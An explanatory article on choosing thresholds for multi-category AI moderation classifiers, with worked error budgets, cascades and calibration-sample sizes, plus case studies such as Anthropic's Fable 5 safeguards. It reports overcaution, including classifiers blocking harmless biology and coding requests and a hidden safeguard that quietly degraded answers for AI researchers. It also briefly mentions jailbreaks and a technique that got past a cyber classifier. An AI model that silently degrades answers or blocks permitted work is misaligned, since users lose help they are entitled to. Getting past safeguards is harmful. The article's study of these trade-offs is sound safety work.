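# Setting thresholds across many harm categories in AI moderation classifiers

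## What a moderation classifier returns and what a threshold decides

A moderation classifier is a program that reads a message and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Today it is usually a language model or built from one. Companies that run AI assistants use classifiers to check both what users write and what the assistant writes back. Most classifiers look for several categories of harm (called "labels" in the machine-learning literature), such as hate, self-harm and violence. For each category, the classifier returns a numerical score that is higher when that kind of harm is more likely.

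A moderation classifier returns a score for each harm category. Someone has to choose a threshold for each category, and the system flags the category when its score is at or above that threshold. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Choosing thresholds is harder with ten or thirty categories than with one, because each added category gives a harmless message another chance of being flagged by mistake.

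### One score per category

OpenAI's free Moderation API is a well-documented example. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described an early version, a small GPT-type model whose final layer they replaced with eight separate output heads, one per category. Each head reads the same internal representation of the message and turns it into one number. A single output layer could also have produced all eight numbers, but they found that separate heads were better at keeping the categories from interfering with each other.

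The current model dates from September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is built on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. It has 13 categories: harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a violent or threatening variant; sexual content and sexual content involving minors; violence and graphic violence; and self-harm, with separate categories for stated intent and instructions.

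For each message, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, gives the full output for a frame from a war film. Violence scored 0.86 and was flagged, graphic violence scored 0.38 and was not, and the other eleven categories all scored below 0.003. OpenAI's reference page, *Moderations*, defines the overall flag as true if any category is flagged, so the violence flag alone made it true.

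This is the any-category rule. If s_c is the score in category c and t_c the threshold there, the system flags the message when s_c ≥ t_c for at least one c. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, use the same rule for a guard that reads the internal activations of the model it protects and scores 29 categories as the text streams out. Their thresholds show how little a score means outside its own category. In one configuration, the thresholds for user prompts run from 10% for threats and for phishing up to 87% for unauthorised access to systems. The threshold for unauthorised access drops to 41% when the guard reads the assistant's reply instead of the prompt. (A lot of their thresholds, especially for prompts with images, sit at exactly 10%. That looks more like the lower limit of a search than a value anybody picked.)

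A common shortcut is to treat the highest category score as the score of the whole message and set one threshold on it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) did this to compare moderation tools with different categories. The company Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's model, described on its page *OpenAI Moderation*, also uses this shortcut. The shortcut is equivalent to the any-category rule with the same threshold for every category. It gives up separate thresholds, which is a large loss if the right ones are as far apart as 10% and 87%. The Mozilla.ai wrapper also marks a category as triggered if its score passes the user's threshold or if OpenAI flagged it, so the user's threshold can add category flags to OpenAI's but can't remove any.

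OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so they can ignore its flags and set their own threshold for each of the 13 scores. The underlying model may change, though. In 2024 OpenAI promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", but it still warns in its current guide that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration, so it is safer to plan for that.

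### Scores from a model that writes its verdict

Many newer guards are language models that write their verdict as text and have no output heads for categories. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues trained from Llama 2, writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line.

There is still a score in there. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine the probability of each token coming next. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logits for the two possible verdicts, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and compute

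p = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

If u is 1.2 and s is 2.0, then p is 0.31. A guard that writes the more likely word will answer "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.3 will flag the message. Writing the more likely word is therefore equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score. Wang and Li offer preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, of which 0.3 is the most sensitive.

A model may spread its probability over "Yes", "yes" and other variants of the same answer, so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the variants among the most likely tokens. In the content-control system that *SIRF* (2026) describes, a few category labels begin with the same token, so the system reads the probability at the first position where the labels differ. Its developers also fit thresholds separately for each model.

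The first token of Llama Guard's answer gives one score for all harm categories combined. To get a score for a single category, Inan and colleagues run the model again with only that category in its instructions. Scoring ten categories this way takes ten runs, while a model with ten output heads would need one.

An operator cannot set a threshold on a classifier that returns only a text verdict. OpenAI's reasoning guard, released with *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), takes a written policy and a message, reasons about them, and states a conclusion. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for it, described on the page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, therefore leaves the score field empty. The same page lists false-positive rates of 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, two benchmarks for over-cautious refusals. Their prompts are harmless but easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic should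 be much lower. An operator who finds the rate too high cannot raise a threshold to reduce it, but can rewrite the policy and measure the rate again.

Wang and Li make the same complaint about Qwen3Guard, an open guard whose answers begin with "Safety: Safe" or similar. They argue that its first-token logits are useless for thresholding, so it can't support adjustable sensitivity. They seem right about the first token, since it is not the verdict, but their conclusion is too strong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the calibration of Qwen3Guard's confidence and the area under its precision-recall curve (explained below), neither of which can be computed without scores. Anyone who has the model's weights can read the probabilities at the position where the verdict appears, much as *SIRF* does, but an interface that returns only text rules out a threshold. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical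 Report* (2025), a streaming version also has a classification head at every token.

Asking the guard to state its confidence as a number is a poor way to get a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared self-stated confidence with token probabilities while allowing only 1% of harmless items to be flagged. On several datasets, self-stated confidence caught no harmful items. Token probabilities can fail too. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.

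### An invented service

To compare ways of choosing thresholds it helps to have one set of numbers that every method can work on. Take an invented service that handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. Its classifier scores ten categories in four groups:

| Group | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Hate and harassment | 3 |
| Self-harm | 3 |
| Sexual | 2 |
| Violence | 2 |

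In each category, the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the scores of harmful messages follow one with mean 4. Both have standard deviation 1. These scores are not probabilities, and many are negative, but this doesn't matter for setting thresholds because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. If the scale is stretched or squeezed and the threshold moves with it, the system flags the same messages. *SIRF* makes the same point about a real deployment, which needs a good ranking more than accurate probabilities.

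The service is simpler than any real one in a few ways:

- A harmless message has the same score in all categories of a group, and its scores in different groups are independent.
- A harmful message belongs to one group only, and it has the same score in all of that group's categories.
- The arithmetic ignores the chance that a harmful message sets off an alarm in a group it doesn't belong to.

Real messages often belong to several categories at once, and scores in related categories are similar but not identical. The last simplification makes the service look slightly worse than it would be. If each group flagged 1% of the messages that don't belong to it, other groups would accidentally flag about 3% of the harmful messages that their own group missed.

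### One score, one threshold

Start with the easiest case and pretend that a single score covers all harm. The operator decides to accept false alarms on 1% of harmless messages. On a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 1% of values lie above 2.326, so that is the threshold. It sits 1.674 standard deviations below the harmful mean of 4, and 95.3% of harmful messages score above it. A day's traffic then looks like this:

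| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 4,765 | 235 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,715 | 985,285 | 1,000,000 |

A false alarm is a flag in a category to which the message does not belong. Here, 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless messages are flagged, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. A miss is a harmful message that no category flags. There are 235, so the miss rate is 4.7% of harmful messages. When there are several categories, a harmful message may go unflagged in a category it belongs to but be flagged in another. This is a category miss, and the message still counts as caught. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 4,765 out of 14,715, or 32%. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate together form the operating point.

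So two flags out of three are wrong, even though the classifier flags only one harmless message in a hundred, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. Precision depends on that ratio as much as on the classifier. When Markov and colleagues labelled randomly chosen messages from OpenAI's traffic, 3.4% had at least one undesired label. At that rate, the same score and threshold would give a precision of 77%. Their rates for single categories ranged from 1.49% for sexual content down to 0.03% for threatening hate. Such estimates rest on few examples, and the paper gives the self-harm rate as 0.09% in one place and 0.04% in another. The invented rate of 0.5% is well below their 3.4%, but their figures describe what developers sent to OpenAI in 2022, and another service's rate could easily differ by a factor of seven.

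The 32% is also an average over everything above the threshold, and messages right at the threshold are much less likely to be harmful. At a score of 2.326, the harmful distribution is about 3.7 times as dense as the harmless one. Weighting that ratio by 5,000 harmful messages to 995,000 harmless ones gives a 1.8% probability that a message with that score is harmful.

Moving the threshold moves the operating point:

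| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.000 | 22,636 | 114 | 18% |
| 2.326 | 9,950 | 235 | 32% |
| 3.000 | 1,343 | 793 | 76% |

Raising the threshold from 2.326 to 3 removes 8,607 false alarms and adds 558 misses, or about fifteen fewer false alarms for each additional miss. The scores provide no basis for judging whether that is a good trade.

### How real classifiers compare

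Plotting precision against recall (the share of harmful messages caught) at every possible threshold gives a precision-recall curve. The area under it, often written AUPRC, summarizes the curve in one number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists this area for all 13 categories on text, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document is from June 2026, but the tests are from the model's release in September 2024.

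In every family, the narrow category scores lower than the broad one. For example, self-harm instructions score 0.673 against 0.841 for self-harm, and threatening hate scores 0.711 against 0.790 for hate. Some of the gap may arise because the narrow categories are rarer in the test set, which reduces the area under the precision-recall curve even if the classifier separates harmful from harmless content equally well.

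For the same reason, the invented score is better than its area under the precision-recall curve suggests. That area is about 0.89 on the service's own traffic, which is inside OpenAI's range, but test sets contain far more harm than that traffic. The evaluation set that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper has 1,680 examples by Inan and colleagues' count, and only eight of them would be harmful at the service's rate of 0.5%. On a test set with a usable number of harmful examples, the invented score would have an area close to 1.

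The area under the curve also averages over thresholds that no operator would use, so Chegini and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to reason before judging safety, and averaged its results over nine benchmarks. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 15.3% of harmless ones. When they raised the threshold until false alarms fell to 1%, it caught 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at that false-alarm rate, compared with 95.3% for the invented score. Benchmarks are harder than everyday traffic, so these results overstate how far a real classifier would fall short of the invented service, but a practitioner should still expect worse numbers than the invented service's.

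## Deciding what a flag does and which errors to limit

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with a flagged message. It may refuse to answer, hand the request to a weaker model, ask a second classifier, put the message in a queue for human reviewers, or report the user to the authorities. A false alarm that only starts a second classifier uses a little computing time, and the user never notices. One that leads to a report can cause the police to investigate an innocent person. Reporting a user should therefore require a higher score than running a second classifier.

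### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Flagging it is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false.

On the invented service, a message with a score of 2.326 has a 1.8% chance of being harmful. An operator who puts the threshold there is therefore treating a miss as about 54 times as bad as a false alarm. Other ratios give other thresholds (still with a single score for all harm):

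| C_miss ÷ C_false | Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.899 | 48 | 2,299 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.748 | 2,986 | 526 | 60% |
| 54 | 2.326 | 9,950 | 235 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.596 | 54,925 | 41 | 8% |

The first row might suit reports to the authorities, if the operator thinks reporting an innocent user is ten times as bad as failing to report a guilty one. The service would still report 48 harmless messages a day and leave 46% of the harmful ones unreported. The last row makes sense if the harm is very serious or if a flag does almost nothing to the user.

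Hardly anyone can put numbers on how bad each kind of error is. It is easier to start with a proposed threshold, use the formula to work out how much worse that threshold treats one error than the other, and ask whether anyone at the company would defend that ratio.

C_miss should also include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model prevents nothing if that model can fulfil the request just as well, and human review the next morning doesn't prevent harm that happens overnight. The action a flag triggers can also differ by category. If a self-harm flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, a false alarm does almost no harm, so the threshold can be low.

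### Which total to limit

With ten categories there are several totals an operator could limit, and they protect different people.

| Quantity | What it measures | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any-category false-alarm rate | Share of harmless messages flagged in at least one category | Ordinary users |
| Miss rate per message | Share of harmful messages that no category flags | Potential victims, taken together |
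| Miss rate per category | Share of one category's messages left unflagged in that category | Potential victims of one kind of harm, especially a rare one |
| Precision of the flagged queue | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | Reviewers, and users whom a flag accuses |
| Severity-weighted cost | Misses and false alarms, each multiplied by its cost | Whoever gets the largest weights |

Limiting one of these error rates can leave another high. Suppose the invented service sets all ten thresholds at 2.326. Every category then has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the four groups raise their false alarms independently, so 3.9% of harmless messages, about 39,200 a day, get flagged in at least one category. The combined rate matters to users because a refusal affects them the same way whichever category caused it.

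The miss rate per message has the opposite weakness, since it can hide very poor performance in a small category. If the invented service received 235 self-harm messages a day, it could miss all of them, catch everything else, and still report a miss rate of 4.7%. The miss rate per category would reveal this. It also counts a miss in one category even when another category flags the message, which matters if the helpline number appears only after a self-harm flag.

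Precision depends on the traffic as well as the thresholds, so using it as a formal target requires separate methods. A severity-weighted loss, though it seems the most complete choice, allows any error to be traded for others, so enough avoided false alarms can offset a missed bomb threat. Operators who use one would be wise to add a hard limit on the worst misses.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If each harmless message has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm.

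### Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. At launch, when a classifier fired, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said then that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the fallback also stops the harm because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

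Anthropic deliberately aimed for many false alarms with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards), since a weak jailbreak may only unlock something inside the margin.

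For cybersecurity, Anthropic published what amounts to an error budget by severity, though without rates. It sorts requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware: the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it: Anthropic expects to block these too, until it can tell which users are authorised.
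- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find: many requests should pass, but the margin still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and patching: any block is a false alarm.

A security professional would call a block in the third class a false alarm, while Anthropic would consider it an intended effect of the margin. Anyone who writes a budget has to decide whether these blocks count as errors before measuring the false-alarm rate, or people will interpret the rate differently.

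On the other side of the ledger, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a result from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known browser-engine vulnerabilities into working attacks. The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so they missed under 1%. But they took 27 turns on average to do so. If an attack needs hundreds of steps this may be early enough, and if one answer is the whole harm it isn't. (Some of the early turns may have been innocent enough.)

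#### What users got

Complaints came quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the user is in an app or using the programming interface. The apps automatically send flagged requests to Opus, while the programming interface blocks them and returns a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when blocked questions counted as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, where Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the combined score was 22.0%. The benchmarks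 aren't comparable, because GPQA is full of the biology and chemistry that the classifiers screen for. Still, the difference is large, and a threshold that is fine for the apps may be far too low for developers who haven't set up a fallback.

Even a fallback can weaken more than one answer because, according to Anthropic's help page, the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and the assistant's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

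The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that rarely fired. Anthropic had a further classifier for requests to help build frontier language models, and at first the system quietly made Fable 5's answers worse when a request was flagged. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and within two days Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the whole category of refusals removed. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. A company spokesperson warned Fortune that users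 might see more false positives after the switch. Hiding the safeguard to keep false alarms low seems a bad trade-off even at 0.03% of traffic, because a user who can't see the flag can't rephrase the request or switch models, and every other user has reason to wonder about their own answers.

The cyber classifier later became stricter still. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more. Its own tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its own account the extra false alarms prevent little harm. Accepting them may have helped get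 the model back on the market, and few operators would think to list a model's suspension among the consequences of a miss.

#### The biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, harmless and dangerous requests often look alike, and waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This argument is convincing for users who never ask about biology, but biologists got little out of the early release.

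On August 7 the company announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. They then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5.

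Moving a threshold could also remove 85% of false alarms, but it would increase misses. In the invented service, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 2.326 to 2.968 to cut false alarms from 9,950 a day to about 1,490, and misses would rise from 235 to 755. To make the same cut while keeping misses at 235, the operator would need a classifier that separates the two kinds of message better, with the harmful mean at 4.64 instead of 4, which retraining can achieve but moving the threshold can't. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to let more through, but the company credits the change to a classifier that has become better at telling harmless from dual-use requests.

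Outsiders can't check how much of the improvement is of this kind. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gave no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier. The 85% drop is in fallbacks, which include correct flags. Part of the drop may also come from the rule change, since some requests no longer count as something to catch.

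### Two-stage cascades

A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute to check everything, and a better one that needs more compute to check only what the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the operator can set the first threshold low.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had no such second check. Its classifiers guard against jailbreaks and are trained using written rules about allowed and forbidden content. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased compute use by 23.7%.

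Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the two thresholds in their cascade by different rules. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break the system), which limits misses. They set the second so that its classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which limits false alarms. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the system refused 0.036% of production traffic.

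The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations and takes almost no extra compute. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If every exchange the probe escalated had been refused instead, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high.

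| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last column is a proxy for the miss rate. A true miss rate would require a fixed set of harmful messages, but attackers keep changing theirs until something works. The column is based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 jailbreaks, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck, but the reduction in computation is clear.

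The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, reported in Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop to 0.05% about a third. The post also describes the 0.05% as the share of harmless queries refused, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, so the true false-alarm rate should be at or slightly below 0.05%.

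In a cascade on the invented service, the first threshold could sit at 1.674, where it catches 99% of harmful messages but also flags 4.7% of harmless ones, about 46,800 a day. A second classifier of the same quality, with its threshold at 2.326, would then check the flagged messages. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the cascade would produce 468 false alarms and miss 283 harmful messages a day, compared with 9,950 false alarms and 235 misses for the single threshold at 2.326.

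Real cascades won't do as well, because the second classifier tends to wrongly flag the same harmless messages as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which is a good reason to use different kinds of model for the two stages. After an escalation, they combine both scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

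A second stage cannot recover a harmful message that the first stage let through, so the cascade's miss rate is at least as high as the first stage's. The first stage's threshold should therefore be as low as the available compute allows. In the version without the probe, the second classifier used about three times as much compute per exchange as the first. Escalating 10% of traffic thus added 30% to the compute used by the first stage, and escalating 30% would have added 90%.

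The cyber safeguards of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 follow the same design, with a probe and then a trained classifier. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5 falls back in up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries in the Sonnet trial. The rate is higher partly because a session contains many queries and the Fable classifiers cover far more subjects. Anthropic could also let the final flag fire so often partly because it does less to the user.

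### When reviewers set the threshold

If people review every flagged message, the number of reviewers largely decides the threshold. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, give the formula. With n moderators who each review r messages an hour for h hours a day, k moderators per message, and V messages a day, the share of messages that gets a review is

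(n × r × h) / (k × V).

The system ranks messages by score, and reviewers work down from the top until the day ends, so the threshold is the score of the last message they review.

Say the invented service has 20 reviewers who each check 100 messages an hour for eight hours, with three reviewers per message. They can handle 5,333 messages a day, which puts the threshold at about 3.04. At that point the queue is 78% harmful, but 843 harmful messages a day never reach it. With one reviewer per message, the same staff can handle 16,000, the threshold drops to about 2.28, and only 214 harmful messages stay out of the queue. A lone reviewer will make more mistakes than a panel of three, of course, so some of that gain disappears again. (Some services use two thresholds, act automatically above the higher one, and give reviewers only the band in between.)

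Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on 540,000 hand-labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Twitter became X. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, since superseded, caught most of the hate only at very low precision. Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, which is too many tweets to delete automatically, but reviewers could start there.

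In the simulation, reviewers saw the tweets with the highest combination of hate score and early engagement first. With the staff that X reported in 2023, they would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Here is what it would take to reach 80% in all eight languages, at 100 tweets an hour:

| Target | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
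| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Weighting misses by engagement halves the staffing needed, because two thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes. This is a severity-weighted budget, and it protects the audience more than the person whom an unnoticed tweet insults. Some of those tweets may also have drawn engagement later, which a ten-minute measurement can't show. The simulation also assumes that reviewers always recognise hate, and do so in time, although the annotators who labelled the data agreed only moderately. The staffing numbers are therefore rough, but any service that knows its reviewers' speed can use the method.

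### Writing an error budget

An error budget is a short document that states how many errors of each kind the service will accept. The team should write it before looking for thresholds, because otherwise the thresholds that are easy to reach tend to become the policy.

1. For each category, write down what a flag does to the user, separately for every app or interface where the outcome differs.
2. Define what counts as an error, including the borderline requests that the service means to block as a margin.
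3. Estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A power of ten is precise enough.
4. Give a maximum miss rate to each category in which a single miss is grave. Leave the others without one for now.
5. Set one maximum for the any-category false-alarm rate, and write it as a daily count too, since "1%" sounds smaller than "9,950 people". Flags that only escalate get their own limit, based on computing cost.
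6. If people review the flags, work out how many they can handle in a day.
7. Check whether all the limits can hold at once.

The last step often fails. Suppose the invented service wants to miss at most 5% of self-harm messages and to flag at most 1% of harmless messages across all categories combined. The first limit puts the self-harm threshold at 2.355, where that group alone flags 0.93% of harmless messages. That leaves about 735 false alarms a day for the other three groups, so their thresholds have to rise to about 3.5, where they miss 30% of their harmful messages. The operator can relax one of the limits, pay for a better classifier, or make the response to a self-harm flag milder. If the service shows the helpline number and answers anyway, for example, those flags no longer need to count towards the 1%.

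## Building the calibration set and checking the scores

To check whether a threshold stays within an error budget, the operator has to test it on a calibration set, which is a set of messages whose correct labels are known. The classifier must not have been trained on these messages, because results on its training data would overstate its accuracy. The set needs a large sample of harmless traffic, harmful examples from every category, and some messages that annotators have checked for all categories. A random sample easily supplies the harmless messages but few harmful ones, since 10,000 random messages from the invented service would contain only 50 harmful examples.

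### The harmless sample

A false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of harmless messages used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. If the invented service's false-alarm rate rose by the same factor, it would get between 19,900 and 35,800 false alarms a day instead of the 9,950 it planned for.

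The sample should therefore come from the service's own traffic. Several later methods formally require calibration and future messages to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Public data rarely comes close to meeting this requirement. When Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on public data only, its area under the precision-recall curve for self-harm was 0.063 on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic raised it to 0.621. Public data worked poorly because real messages were longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate. The experiment tested training data, but the same differences would also distort a threshold calibrated on public data. OpenAI publishes results for its current moderation model on public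 data only, so developers can't use those results to determine the false-alarm rate on their own service.

Raw traffic also contains some harm, and although only 0.5% of messages are harmful, they affect the threshold disproportionately because they tend to have the highest scores. Suppose the invented service, still with a single score for all harm, picks the threshold that flags 1% of unlabelled traffic. That threshold is 2.55 instead of 2.326, so it flags only 0.54% of harmless messages and misses 367 harmful ones a day instead of 235. Annotators can prevent this by labelling only the messages that score above 2, because lower-scoring messages can't affect a threshold above 2. Even with four groups of categories, only about 920 of the 10,000 messages score above 2 in at least one group.

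The precision of a false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless messages lie above the threshold. For a target of 1%:

| Harmless sample | Messages above the threshold | 95% range for the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% |

A reasonable aim is to have 100 harmless messages score above each threshold. For a category limited to flagging 0.1% of harmless messages, that requires a sample of 100,000 harmless messages.

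Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, show how much one example can matter in a small calibration set. They tested guards that screen instructions to kitchen robots and recalibrated them on 71 harmless instructions, so each threshold depended on the one or two that scored highest. When they let Qwen3Guard flag two of the 71 instead of one, the share of runs in which a robot carried out a plainly worded harmful instruction unflagged fell from 85% to 19%.

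### How many harmful examples

Suppose a classifier catches all n harmful examples of a category. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is a, the classifier catches one random example with probability 1 − a, and all n with probability (1 − a)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most a, the operator needs a sample large enough that a classifier with a higher miss rate would get a clean result at most 5% of the time:

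(1 − a)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − a).

For a = 5% this gives 58.4, so 59 examples. For a = 1% it gives 299.

An operator with ten categories makes the claim ten times. If every category were slightly worse than claimed and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 40%. Dividing the 5% by ten fixes this. Each claim then has an error probability of 0.5%, and the chance that any of them is false can't exceed the sum, 5%, however much the categories overlap. Putting 0.005 in place of 0.05 in the formula gives the last column:

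| Claimed miss rate | Examples for one category | Examples per category for ten joint claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 5% | 59 | 104 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 528 |

So the joint claim costs less than twice as much per category. (Conformal risk control, which limits only the average loss, can work with as few as 19 examples for a 5% limit.)

A sample of 59 leaves no room for a single miss, though. On the invented service, a group with its threshold at 2.326 has a true miss rate of 4.7%, which is within the limit, but it would catch all 59 examples only about 6% of the time. To pass with a probability of 80%, the group would need a true miss rate of 0.38%, and the threshold for that flags 9.2% of harmless messages. A larger sample that allows a few misses makes the same claim with far fewer false alarms:

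| Misses allowed | Examples needed | True miss rate that passes 80% of the time | False alarms at that threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 0.38% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 93 | 0.89% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 208 | 1.9% | 2.7% |

The operator labels the 149 extra examples only once, but the extra false alarms recur every day. The operator has to set the number of allowed misses in advance, because anyone who keeps adding examples until the test passes will eventually pass it.

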